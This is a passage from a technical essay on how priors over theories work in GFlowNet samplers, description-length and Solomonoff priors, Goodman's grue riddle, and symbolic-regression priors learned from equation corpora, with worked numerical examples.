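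So training has to include theories that the network wouldn't produce by itself. Hu, Jain and colleagues mixed in samples from a more random version of the network and replayed earlier samples. For arithmetic, they seeded the replay store with the demonstrations. They still list exploration as an open problem, especially when the hidden text is more complex.

### Raising the reward to a power

Researchers often train on $R(\tau)^{1/T}$ instead of $R(\tau)$, where $T$ is a *temperature*. A temperature below 1 concentrates the samples on the best theories, and one above 1 spreads them out. Since the reward is a product, the power applies to both factors:

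$$R(\tau)^{1/T}=P(\tau)^{1/T}\,P(D\mid\tau)^{1/T}$$

At $T=1/2$, every bit of prior advantage and every observation counts twice. In the number game, with an 8-bit penalty on the exception, the plain "powers of two" rule led "powers of two except 32" by 138 to 1 after four examples. That lead grows to about 19,000 to 1 at $T=1/2$. At $T=2$ it falls to 12 to 1, and the probability that 32 belongs drops from 99% to 92%.

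Applying the power to the likelihood alone changes the balance between prior and data. If the power reduces each example's evidence to a tenth, the exception needs 360 examples instead of 36 to overcome its penalty.

Lowering the temperature of each word choice, as ordinary chatbot settings do, has a different effect from lowering it over whole theories. Suppose a model begins a theory with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. The B theory is the most likely of the three, at 40% against 30% for each A theory. Applying $T=1/2$ to whole theories raises its probability to 47%, but applying it word by word lowers it to 31%, below the 35% for each A theory.

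The scale of a score can also set a temperature implicitly. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) defines a "posterior" over lines of reasoning as proportional to the exponential of a reward, so doubling the reward is the same as halving the temperature. At the end, the system draws several lines of reasoning and keeps only the answer from the one with the best score, rather than averaging over them as a posterior is meant to allow.

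### One theory with many spellings

Trajectory balance accounts for multiple routes to the same finished object, but not for different finished objects that mean the same thing. In a grammar with variables, addition, powers and compulsory brackets, the sum of $x$, $y$ and $z$ can be written in twelve ways, including $(x+y)+z$ and $z+(y+x)$, while $x^{(y^z)}$ can be written in only one. All thirteen strings are equally long, so a length-based prior gives each the same weight, $w$. The sum therefore gets a total weight of $12w$, an unintended advantage of 3.6 bits over $x^{(y^z)}$. With four variables, the sum can be written in 120 ways and the advantage is 6.9 bits.

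The correction is to group the spellings into *equivalence classes*, one for each distinct theory, and to share the reward among the members of a class:

$$R(\text{spelling})=\frac{P(\text{class})\,P(D\mid\text{class})}{\text{number of spellings in the class}}$$

Each spelling of the sum now has a prior weight of $w/12$, so together they have a weight of $w$. Allowing only one standard spelling, such as alphabetical order with brackets from the left, has the same effect.

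In *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2025) measured a closely related distortion. Their network built connected graphs of six nodes, and each of the 112 possible shapes had a reward of 1. An uncorrected GFlowNet favoured shapes with little symmetry, because numbering their nodes differently gives more distinct versions. A shape with no symmetry has 720 versions and the fully connected shape has one, so equal rewards turned into odds of 720 to 1, or 9.5 bits. The learned $Z$ was 26,706 instead of 112. There are 26,704 connected graphs on six numbered nodes, so training had in effect counted each numbered version as a separate theory. Dividing each reward by the number of versions made the frequencies equal and brought $Z$ to 112.

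The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. When Kim and colleagues assembled molecules from ready-made fragments, the uncorrected network overused symmetric fragments, which offer several equivalent places to attach the next fragment. Its 5,000 sampled molecules contained 5,220 cyclohexane rings, compared with 1,042 after correction. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) describes the same kind of error for a single step. If three equivalent ways of adding a node are treated as different actions, the flow becomes three times too large. The remedy is to add up their probabilities.

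Counting versions of a small graph is quick, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same thing, and an English sentence has any number of paraphrases. Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that many programs can implement one causal model and expect the system to learn which are equivalent. Their framework lets several equivalent models be true at once, but it still depends on the network recognising the equivalence.

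### When the proposal becomes a second prior

Engineers can also draw theories from any convenient source and correct the results afterwards. In *importance sampling*, a proposal distribution $q$ supplies the candidates, and each draw $\tau_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{P(\tau_i)\,P(D\mid\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}$$

Dividing by $q$ cancels the effect of suggesting some theories more often than others. Suppose a language model suggests rain 90% of the time and the sprinkler 10% of the time, while the declared prior is still 1/4 and 3/4. A thousand draws contain about 900 suggestions of rain, each with a weight of 0.25, and 100 of the sprinkler, each with a weight of 4.5. The totals are 225 and 450, which gives the correct posterior of 1/3 for rain. If someone leaves out part of the weight, the answer changes:

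| Weight on each draw | Effective prior | Probability of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Prior × likelihood ÷ proposal | Declared prior | 33% |
| Prior × likelihood | Declared prior × proposal | 82% |
| Likelihood only | Proposal | 93% |

This is because a theory's total weight is proportional to $q(\tau)\,w(\tau)$, so without the division, $q$ stays in the product and acts exactly as a prior does. Even with correct weights, a few draws may carry most of the total. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the weights, once the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Here the thousand draws have an effective sample size of about 219. Reweighting also can't recover the hose theory if it is never drawn.

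*Sequential Monte Carlo* keeps a whole population of theories. It reweights them as evidence arrives, replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones, and then alters the copies so that the population doesn't collapse onto a few theories. To leave the posterior intact, a change from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ can go through the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{P(D\mid\tau')}{P(D\mid\tau)}\cdot\frac{P(\tau')}{P(\tau)}\cdot\frac{q(\tau\mid\tau')}{q(\tau'\mid\tau)}\right)$$

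*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) applies both ideas to theories written in English, with a language model proposing the revisions. The model's probabilities were not available, so the Metropolis–Hastings version keeps only the first ratio. If the proposals did not depend on the current theory, this shortened rule would converge to the proposal distribution times the likelihood, with the language model as the prior. In the actual system, the model receives the current theory's errors on a batch of data before it proposes a revision, so some of the data influence the result twice. The paper states that the method's target is close to the posterior but not equal to it.

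The method still works well. One task was to discover that a label depends on whether the sum of a number's digits is even. The sequential Monte Carlo version reached 100% accuracy every time, while an unweighted vote among five ordinary runs averaged 67.2%. But this task hardly tests the prior. Under the paper's likelihood, each wrong label lowers a theory's score by 4.2 bits, so ten mistakes outweigh a prior advantage of 42 bits. The hidden prior would matter much more in the cases that motivated Scientist AI, where the rival theories fit the data equally well.

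LawZero's design only partly avoids this problem. The Explainer's proposals carry no probabilities of their own, but the answer still depends on which statements it proposes if the Predictor's probabilities are inconsistent. When those probabilities are consistent, averaging over any statement gives the same answer.

### Checking the sampler against its declared prior

Engineers can test that consistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026) proposes comparing a model's direct answer with the average over a hidden cause that the model has to infer. A model that uses the earlier figures for the lawn should give a probability of 0.35 when asked directly whether the street is wet. Any other answer is inconsistent with those figures. But answering 0.35 doesn't show that the prior is good, because a strange prior can also be consistent.

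Comparing the sampler with the prior is easiest when the theories are few enough to list. Kim and colleagues computed the exact probability of every possible result in a space of 72,296 graphs, which showed how far the uncorrected network was from its target. Designers of a theory sampler could do the same with a small grammar. They could also remove the data by setting every likelihood to 1. The sampling frequencies should then equal the prior, and if the prior sums to 1 over distinct theories, $Z$ should be 1. Missing theories would lower $Z$, and duplicate spellings would raise it. A sampler that passes this test may still lose theories once the reward includes real data again, because the good theories are then fewer and further apart.

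For larger spaces, da Silva and colleagues compare the network with its target on small random groups of objects. Within each group, they rescale the network's probabilities to add up to 1 and do the same for the rewards, so they don't have to sum the rewards over the whole space. On two tasks where they could also compute the exact error, the two measures ranked samplers very similarly (correlations of 0.99 and 0.90), and the group test was up to a thousand times faster.

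A popular accuracy score, based on the average reward of the samples, can be badly misleading. In tests on generating sets, two faulty types of GFlowNet scored 100%, while a correctly trained one scored 93.7%. The faulty ones sample in proportion to the reward multiplied by an extra factor that training doesn't determine, which amounts to another hidden prior. The score didn't detect this problem because it measures only whether the samples have high rewards, and many of theirs did.

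A network that writes theories as text can compute the probability of any given theory in one pass, so engineers can check whether the ratio of its probabilities for two theories matches the ratio of their rewards. This check would expose the missing hose immediately if somebody thought to test it. Bengio suggests making sure that the sampler considers every theory in the scientific literature. Any modes still missing would then be theories that humans have missed too.

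## Priors from description length and program length

A prior can't give infinitely many theories the same weight, because each one's share would be zero. The $2^{-L}$ rule of a description-length prior avoids this problem, as long as the descriptions use the right kind of code.

### Why a code is also a prior

Suppose an engineer encodes four explanations of the wet lawn as strings of bits: 0 for the sprinkler, 10 for rain, 110 for the neighbour's hose and 111 for dew. This is a *prefix code* because no codeword is the beginning of another. A reader can therefore split a run of codewords even when there are no spaces between them, so 0110100 can only mean sprinkler, hose, rain, sprinkler.

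Now flip a fair coin, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, until the flips spell a codeword. Any particular codeword of $L$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-L}$. Since no codeword begins with another one, the same flips can't spell two of them, and the probabilities add up to at most 1:

$$\sum_\tau 2^{-L(\tau)} \le 1$$

This is the *Kraft inequality*. For the four lawn theories the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so the weights already form a prior. If the sum is below 1, dividing every weight by it gives a proper prior and leaves the odds unchanged. Without the prefix condition, the weights could sum to infinity. There are $2^L$ strings of $L$ bits, so giving each of them $2^{-L}$ would add 1 to the sum for every length, and there are infinitely many lengths.

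Choosing a code means choosing a prior, even unintentionally, and the correspondence also works in reverse. A prior probability of $P$ matches a codeword of $\log_2(1/P)$ bits, so the original lawn prior of 1/4 for rain and 3/4 for the sprinkler gives codewords of 2 bits and 0.42 bits.

Small differences between sensible codes affect the posterior. In the number game, suppose one bit after each rule records whether an exception follows, and 7 more bits then name the excepted number. "Powers of two except 32" then takes 7 more bits than "powers of two". The Elias gamma code, a common alternative that can express arbitrarily large numbers, uses about $2\log_2 n$ bits for a number $n$, or 11 bits for 32. After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the posterior odds favor the plain rule by 69 to 1 under the 7-bit code and by 1,105 to 1 under the gamma code. The rule with the exception needs 32 examples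 to catch up under the 7-bit code and 50 under the gamma code.

### The shortest two-part message

Imagine sending the data to somebody who knows the code but hasn't seen the data. The sender can transmit a theory first, and then the data in a code suited to that theory. The correspondence between codes and probabilities applies again, so the second part takes $\log_2(1/P(D\mid\tau))$ bits. With a prior of $2^{-L(\tau)}$, the whole message has length

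$$L(\tau)+\log_2\frac{1}{P(D\mid\tau)}=\log_2\frac{1}{P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau)}$$

The right side is smallest when prior times likelihood is largest, so the theory in the shortest two-part message has the highest posterior probability.

Here are the lengths for the number game, assuming that a simple rule takes 10 bits, the exception adds 8 as before, and a bare list adds 7 bits for each number on it:

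| Theory | Bits for the theory | Bits for the four examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 10 | 11.2 | 21.2 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 18 | 10.3 | 28.3 |
| Even numbers | 10 | 22.6 | 32.6 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 38 | 8.0 | 46.0 |

The 7.1-bit gap between the first two rows is the 138 to 1 lead from the earlier calculation, expressed in bits. In the last row, the theory memorises the data, which shortens the encoding of the examples but lengthens the theory by nearly as much.

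The *minimum description length principle* is to choose the theory that gives the shortest message. Rathmanner and Hutter describe it as a practical approximation that restricts the theories to codes people can compute. It still selects a single theory. In the wet lawn example, the best two-part message specifies the sprinkler and takes 1.15 bits. A code based on the average over rain and sprinkler takes 0.57 bits, because it uses no bits to specify which theory is right.

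### Programs as codewords

A code for theories covers only the theories that its designer thought to make expressible. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using computer programs as the codewords. Take a *universal* computer $U$, meaning one that can imitate any other, and feed it random bits as its program. The probability that its output starts with the data $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

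where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x*$ means any output that begins with $x$. The sum runs over *minimal* programs, which stop producing $x$ if somebody removes bits from the end. To predict the next bit, one divides $M(x1)$, the total for the data followed by a 1, by $M(x)$. Each program either reproduces the data or doesn't, so learning amounts to crossing out the programs that have made a mistake.

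*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) illustrates the preference for short programs with two Python programs. One prints zeros forever, and the other prints ten zeros followed by ones forever. With single-space indentation, they are 22 and 66 characters long. At 8 bits per character, the prior favors the first program by 352 bits. Neither program is the shortest possible, so the true gap is probably smaller. After ten zeros, both programs still fit the data, and nearly all of their combined weight is on the next digit being another zero.

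The length of the shortest program for $x$ is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K(x)$. A program one bit longer than the shortest contributes half as much to the sum, and Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the shortest one dominates, so $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$. The definition of $M$ still counts duplicate programs separately, whereas duplicates are an error to correct in a GFlowNet with a declared prior over distinct theories.

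The sum also includes probabilistic theories. The theory that a coin lands heads 60% of the time is a mixture of many definite sequences, and a program can produce this mixture from the random bits it reads. Rathmanner and Hutter show that averaging over all computable probabilistic theories, each weighted by $2^{-K}$, gives the same result as $M$ up to a constant factor.

So Solomonoff's prior gives every computable theory a weight above zero, including hostile programs such as simulations of agents with their own aims. The claim that exactly 100% of ravens are black gets some weight because 1 is an easy number to write. A theory invented after the data came in already had a prior, which is small if the theory merely lists the data. By the earlier bound on log loss, a predictor using this prior loses at most about $K$ bits more in total than one that knew the true theory from the start.

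The pool excludes theories that no computer could carry out, and *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) notes that it is hard to know whether nature is computable. But the bound on how much worse the average can do than any predictor in the pool holds on every possible sequence, so even in an uncomputable world the average does nearly as well as the pool's best predictor.

### What a change of language costs

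Program lengths depend on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits how much. Suppose an interpreter for language $V$, written in language $U$, takes $c$ bits. Putting it in front of any $V$ program makes a $U$ program with the same output, so

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c$$

for every $x$. An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality. The constant depends on the two languages and never on the theory.

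Suppose the constant is 100 bits both ways. A theory that is 20 bits shorter than its rival in one language can be 80 bits longer in the other. Its prior odds then go from a million to one in favour to about $10^{24}$ to one against. If the two theories' lengths move in opposite directions, the gap can change by 200 bits. The number of observations needed to make up the difference depends, as before, on how much each one is worth:

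| True theory and rival | Bits per observation | To make up 100 bits | To make up 200 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two, against even numbers | 2.84 | 36 | 71 |
| Powers of two except 32, against the plain rule | 0.22 | 450 | 900 |
| 60% coin, against a fair coin | 0.029 | 3,400 | 6,900 |
| 51% coin, against a fair coin | 0.00029 | 350,000 | 690,000 |
| Two theories that agree on all available data | 0 | never | never |

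A hundred bits is also a small allowance, since it is about twelve characters of ordinary text and interpreters for practical programming languages run to thousands of characters.

The theorem applies only to universal languages. A grammar for equations usually isn't universal, and the difference in description length between two limited languages can grow with the size of the theory. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that someone who had never heard of differential equations might find Newton's mechanics as unwieldy as Ptolemy's epicycles, because they could only use it through a huge table of precomputed answers. In such cases, one language may need exponentially more bits than another.

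### Green, grue and the choice of language

Nelson Goodman's 1955 riddle about emeralds shows how a description-length prior depends on the choice of language. The riddle uses two invented words, "grue" for things that are green before 2030 and blue from then on, and "bleen" for things that are blue before 2030 and green from then on. English needs about fifty more characters to say that all emeralds are grue than to say that they are all green. A language that has words for grue and bleen but not for green and blue needs the extra characters for green emeralds, which it must describe as grue before 2030 and bleen from then on. At 8 bits a character, the longer description is penalised by about 400 bits in either language. If two people had seen the same emeralds but used different languages, one would be almost certain that emeralds will be green in 2030, and the other that they will be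 blue.

*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) generalises the riddle in several short theorems. A universal language is a computable matching of strings to theories. Swapping a finite number of the strings gives another universal language. Any finite set of theories can therefore be in any order of length, depending on the language, and no theory is more probable than another in every language.

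Collecting data first doesn't remove the problem. Given any finite data and any finite set of theories that fit them, some language still ranks those theories in any order one chooses. The data also don't narrow down what could happen next, because for every possible continuation, some theory predicts the data so far followed by that continuation. Simplicity can't single out one language either, since every universal language is the simplest by its own measure, because all the others need an interpreter written in it.

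These theorems prove that awkward languages exist, but not that anybody would have reason to use one. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that some universal machine can produce any given string from a single bit, but they call such machines pathological because the designer would have to know the string beforehand. They suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. They admit that nobody has agreed on a reference machine and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

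The test rules out a language with a million random bits hidden inside it, but not the grue language, because translating English into the grue language takes the same few hundred bits as translating back.

Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect", meaning it matters less as learning problems get larger. A language without the word green can define it once and reuse the definition in every later theory. This argument is right about the total length of a large body of theory, but he grants that the choice of words could still decide a prediction about emeralds. In his view, why green fits the structure of the world and grue goes against it is a puzzle about the world that no analysis of language will solve.

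Muhlstein argues that people inherit their sense of simplicity. They have already learned a great deal through evolution, culture and earlier science, and each generation starts from what the last one believed. A straight line $y=Ax+b$ and a parabola $y=x^2+Ax+b$ have the same number of adjustable constants, yet a researcher will often have good reason to try one before the other. On this account, a good description language contains a lot of previous evidence, which makes it an odd choice for a prior that is supposed to come before the evidence.

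### Waiting for data, or starting with it

The usual defence is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. If the constant between two languages is 100 bits, each language's version of $M$ gives every sequence at least $2^{-100}$ times the probability that the other gives it. The total log loss of a predictor with the less suitable language is therefore at most 100 bits higher, however long it runs. Both versions give zero probability to the same events, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem their predictions about future data converge with probability 1.

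This is a strong defence for routine forecasting, where a hundred bits of loss spread over millions of predictions is negligible. But the bound limits only the total loss. A speaker of the grue language can match an English speaker on every emerald until the end of 2029, then lose 400 bits on the first one they see in January 2030. Neither speaker loses anything on a question that no observation will ever settle, so their answers to it never converge.

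Rathmanner and Hutter's other suggestion is to include background knowledge $y$. One can place $y$ before the sequence $x$ and predict the continuation of $yx$, or measure each theory's length with $y$ available as an extra input, written $K(\tau\mid y)$. They treat the two methods as nearly equivalent in theory. In the extreme case, $y$ could be the whole of science, which would make the sequence so long that the choice of language should hardly matter.

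This works when the background knowledge bears on the question. If an arbitrary choice of language gives a bad theory of planetary motion a 100-bit advantage, centuries of astronomical records will easily outweigh it. The records also link colours to wavelengths of light and to the structure of atoms, but whether this helps with grue depends on how much the odd language redefines. If it redefines only the colour words, the theory that emeralds are grue needs a separate explanation of why the link changes in 2030. If the words for wavelengths and atoms also change meaning on that day, everything written before 2030 fits the odd language as well as it fits English.

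### The dilemma about computability

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior. Finding $K(x)$ requires knowing which shorter programs will eventually print $x$ and which will run forever, and no general procedure can determine this. Computable substitutes stop the search after a fixed time or penalize slow programs. Levin's version of complexity, for example, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Rathmanner and Hutter compare Solomonoff's ideal to perfect chess, which nobody can compute but which still guides the design of good chess programs.

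Neth argues that this defence and the defence by convergence undermine each other, because the convergence results hold for the ideal prior but fail for its substitutes. The proof uses an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by making the next bit 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, and making it 1 otherwise. The predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

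A program consisting of the predictor's own code and a few extra lines can compute the sequence. If that program is 10,500 bits long, Solomonoff's predictor would lose at most about 10,500 bits in total, while the computable predictor will have lost at least a million bits after a million steps.

Every computable prior therefore gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two computable priors can rule out different ones. For example, a predictor that always gives the next bit a 50% chance of being zero gives an endless run of zeros a probability of 0, while one that always gives zero a 100% chance gives that run a probability of 1. Both are computable, and if the data are all zeros they will disagree forever. Neth also cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that when one prior allows something another rules out, the first must give some probability to the two moving towards complete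 disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

The guarantee that the choice of language won't matter in the end therefore holds only for priors that no machine can use. Neth doubts that a physical system can hold a belief that it has no way to compute. This doubt counts against the reply that the ideal prior is what a system really believes and the computable one is just a tool for reporting it.

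The dilemma defeats the claim to universality, but it seems less damaging to an engineering project. Designers can agree on a restricted class of theories and give every one of them some weight. Two such priors rule out the same things, so they converge. Neth objects that this assumes something about the world beyond computability, and the designers would have to accept that. The sequence in Putnam's proof is also unusual, because whatever generates it must run a copy of the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. An adversary with a stolen copy could do this on purpose. Losing theories that take too long to run is probably a bigger problem in practice.

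Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much worse an imperfect predictor does than the ideal Bayesian one. Suppose a trained network's average log loss over whole sequences is within $\eta$ bits of the ideal predictor's. If the true theory is drawn from the prior, the network's extra prediction error is only of order $\eta$. But for a particular theory with prior weight $w$, the extra error can be of order $\eta/w$, and they prove that this can happen for infinitely many theories.

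Their construction takes an opening stretch of data to which the ideal average gives a probability of one in a million, and replaces the network's next 10,000 predictions with coin flips. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the average loss, because that opening almost never occurs in training. In a world where it does occur, all 10,000 predictions are worthless. A trained network can therefore be badly wrong when a long theory with a tiny prior is true, without any sign of it in the training loss. Li and Teng suggest adding synthetic data from rare but important kinds of problem.

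### Do language models already approximate Solomonoff's prior?

Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. If so, a program-length prior and a language-model prior would be nearly the same. A language model can compress a text to which it gives probability $P$ into about $\log_2(1/P)$ bits. The model's weights, the compressed text, a random seed and a count of decoding steps together make a program that prints the text and then continues it. Wan and Mei add up $2^{-\text{length}}$ over these programs, one for each seed, and call the total $\overline{M}(x)$. This total can't exceed Solomonoff's $M(x)$, because the programs are a subset of all programs, and it gets larger as training lowers the model's loss.

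Including the model's weights would normally make these programs very long. A model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, has 128 billion bits of weights. Wan and Mei leave the weights out of the program length by building them into the universal machine. The invariance theorem allows this, but the constant between their machine and an ordinary one could then be around 128 billion bits, compared with the 100 bits that caused the problems described above. The machine's language then contains everything the model learned from its training text.

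Their other main result is that the model's next-word probabilities match the predictions of $\overline{M}$. This is close to true by construction, since they built $\overline{M}$ from the model's own probabilities. The important step is from $\overline{M}$ to $M$, where they give an inequality but don't estimate the gap. Any compression program yields a lower bound on $M$ in the same way, and Rathmanner and Hutter already count ordinary file compressors as crude approximations of Kolmogorov complexity.

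Neth's dilemma also applies to language models. Because a language model is computable, there are simple sequences it will never learn to predict from context, such as one that always continues with the word to which the model gives the lowest probability. Wan and Mei use the convergence of Solomonoff's predictor to explain how models learn from examples in a prompt, but *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds for Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor and doesn't automatically extend to Transformers, the networks behind most language models. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that language models are lossy compressors in Shannon's sense and don't estimate Solomonoff induction.

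Wan and Mei report that, on tasks such as spam detection, prompts worked better with examples on which the model had been uncertain than with easy examples. This result fits their theory, but also the ordinary idea that people and machines learn more from what they haven't already learned.

In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues generated training data by running random programs on a universal machine, with limits on length and running time, and trained several kinds of network to predict the output. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Transformers did best, though they got worse on sequences longer than those in training. The prior comes from a machine that the researchers chose before training, so they know which language it depends on. Ordinary language models learn from human writing, and nobody chose a language for their prior in this way.

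### Citing a theory instead of writing it out

In 2024, Bengio similarly proposed describing published theories by citing them. A new theory has to be written out, but its description is shorter if it can build on concepts already on record.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let one bit say whether a citation or a full description follows, and let a citation take 27 bits, as in the earlier example:

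| Theory | Bits without the catalogue | Bits with the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Published, simple | 300 | 28 |
| Published, complicated | 2,000 | 28 |
| A 100-bit change to the complicated published theory | 2,100 | 128 |
| Unpublished, simple | 300 | 301 |
| Unpublished, complicated | 2,000 | 2,001 |

Adding the catalogue makes an unpublished theory's description one bit longer, so when predicting data, the new prior's total log loss is at most one bit higher than the old one's. If the true theory is in the literature, the loss can be nearly 2,000 bits lower.

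The catalogue changes the odds between theories far more. Without it, the simple unpublished theory is 1,700 bits ahead of the complicated published one, but with it the simple theory is 273 bits behind, which puts the odds against it at about $10^{82}$ to one. The simple theory could catch up with 97 observations that each favor it by 2.84 bits, or about 9,400 that each favor it by 0.029 bits. If the two theories agree on all available data, it will never catch up. Rathmanner and Hutter give Copernicus as an example of an elegant new theory replacing a cumbersome old one. With a catalogue compiled just before he published in 1543, a citation would have been enough to specify Ptolemy's epicycles.

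The preference for simplicity disappears among published theories. Each takes 28 bits to specify, whatever its length, so the most complicated theories gain the most prior probability. Abandoned theories take the same number of bits as accepted ones. Designers could give shorter codewords to works that scientists cite more often. The prior would then favour established ideas over others that have been published, but it would also follow scientific fashion. Bengio expects the data to eliminate the bad theories in the published record, but the data can do this only where they bear on the question.

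A catalogue can also cause the same evidence to be counted twice. Scientists often publish a theory because it explains certain measurements. If those measurements are also in the training data, they raise the theory's likelihood after already helping it get into the catalogue. The reduction in description length also doesn't depend on how strong the evidence is. Publishing the simple theory in the table shortens its description from 301 bits to 28, even without any new observations.

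A language with the scientific literature built in isn't natural by Rathmanner and Hutter's test, because its interpreter would have to contain the literature. Yet they also suggest measuring length with background knowledge as an extra input, which amounts to using such a language if that knowledge is all of science. Building in the literature is much less arbitrary than building in grue, since people put a lot of work into finding and testing the literature's ideas, but it makes the prior a summary of what humans have thought so far.

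Bengio and colleagues also suggest making sure that the sampler considers every published theory, which does not require a catalogue in the prior. Under a plain description-length prior, the system would consider the complicated published theory, and the simple unpublished one would keep its 1,700-bit advantage, provided that the sampler found it.

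## Priors learned from past equations

A catalogue of published theories can raise the prior probability only of theories already in it, but past science can also inform the prior for new theories if that prior favours equations built from familiar parts. Researchers have tried this in *symbolic regression*, the search for the equation behind a set of measurements. Short equations are few enough for a computer to list them all, so researchers can keep the data and the list fixed, change the prior, and see how the ranking of equations changes.

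### An equation as a tree

Ordinary regression starts with a formula, such as a straight line, and adjusts its constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the formula. Programs usually store each candidate formula as a tree. In the tree for $\theta_0+\theta_1x^3$, the plus sign is at the top and has two branches. One leads to the adjustable constant $\theta_0$. The other leads to a multiplication sign, which joins $\theta_1$ to a power operator with branches to $x$ and 3. The tree has seven *nodes*, three of which are operators.

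Most equation-search programs mutate and recombine random equations, and they can miss good ones. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) describes a program that builds every tree of up to about ten nodes from a chosen set of operators and fits the constants in each. A full run takes around 200 hours of processor time. On 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve, the program found the right formula with seven nodes. Of five other leading programs, one found an unnecessarily long version and four missed it. Because the exhaustive search tries every equation those operators allow within its size limit, a strange equation that ranks first must be due to the prior, the likelihood or the data.

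### Counting the symbols

The plainest prior for these trees is a description length. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, give the structure of an equation a cost of

$$k\log_2 n+\sum_j\log_2 c_j$$

bits, where $k$ is the number of nodes, $n$ is the number of different symbols in the tree, and the $c_j$ are any whole numbers that appear. The first term is there because $n$ symbols can fill $k$ places in $n^k$ ways. (The original papers use natural logarithms. One of their units, the nat, is 1.44 bits, and the figures here are converted.)

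Here is the cost of two equations that return below as rival descriptions of the expanding universe, counting every adjustable constant as the same symbol:

| Equation | Nodes | Different symbols | $k\log_2 n$ | Whole numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_0x^x$ | 5 | 4 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 bits |
| $\theta_0+\theta_1x^3$ | 7 | 6 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 19.7 bits |

So $\theta_0x^x$ starts 9.7 bits ahead, or about 820 to 1.

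The message must also include the fitted values of the adjustable constants. The code rounds each constant to steps of about 3.5 standard errors, because finer steps would add more bits than they save in describing the data. It also uses one bit for the sign. A constant of 4.1 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 7.9 bits, and ten times more precision would add 3.3 bits. Adding the bits for the data gives the two-part message from the previous section.

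This prior doesn't depend on how an equation's symbols are arranged. The equations $\sin(\sin(x_0+x_1))$ and $\sin(x_0)+\sin(x_1)$ both have five nodes and use the same symbols, so they get the same probability. Bartlett and colleagues point out that a physicist would consider the sum far more likely than the nested sine.

### The Bayesian machine scientist

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and five colleagues took a step towards such expectations in *A Bayesian machine scientist* (2020). Their program's prior comes from 4,080 formulas in Wikipedia, collected from its list of scientific equations named after people. If $n_o$ is the number of times operator $o$ appears in equation $m$, the prior is

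$$P(m)\propto\exp\Big[-\sum_o\big(\alpha_o n_o+\beta_o n_o^2\big)\Big]$$

The team chose $\alpha_o$ and $\beta_o$ so that equations drawn from the prior match the Wikipedia formulas in how often each operator appears on average and how much that count varies. Of the many distributions that would match, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds as little information as possible beyond those two facts.

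None of these numbers is negative, so every extra operator lowers the prior. The most probable single equation therefore has no operators, as in $y=\text{constant}$. Equations drawn from the prior still average as many operators as the Wikipedia formulas, because long equations far outnumber short ones.

The program explores equations by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It changes a symbol, adds a term or replaces a branch, then accepts or rejects the result according to the posterior. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) reports that the program produces equations resembling the corpus when it runs without data. This is the check described earlier for learned samplers, with every likelihood set to 1. In the same paper, a prior written for adsorption, the way molecules stick to surfaces, replaces the Wikipedia prior.

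In 2025, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compared the Bayesian program with PySR, a popular program that picks the equation beyond which added complexity improves accuracy only slightly. They generated data from a straight line and from a constant, with 10, 100 or 1,000 points and four levels of noise. The Bayesian program identified the constant in all twelve settings. PySR identified it in none, because its selection rule cannot pick the simplest equation on the list. On the line, the Bayesian program was usually right, though it chose an equation that was too simple when the noise was high. PySR overfitted badly at high noise.

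These results are good evidence for using a prior that penalises complexity, but much weaker evidence for learning that prior from Wikipedia. The corpus prior assigns its highest probability to a constant, so the second test was very unlikely to count against it. The prior also shares the problem with sines, because it counts operators but ignores their positions.

### Which operators go together

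Bartlett and colleagues therefore borrowed the *Katz back-off model* from language processing, where it estimates the probability of a word from the words before it. In an equation's tree, the symbols above a node take the place of the preceding words. Their corpus has 161 equations: 100 from the Feynman Lectures on Physics, 20 from other textbooks, and 41 from Wikipedia pages.

1. Turn every equation in the corpus into a tree, and count how often each symbol appears directly below each other symbol.
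2. Divide to get probabilities. If 30 of 100 sines have a bare variable inside, a variable inside a sine gets about 30%.
3. Shave a little off these probabilities, to leave some for combinations that the corpus happens not to contain.
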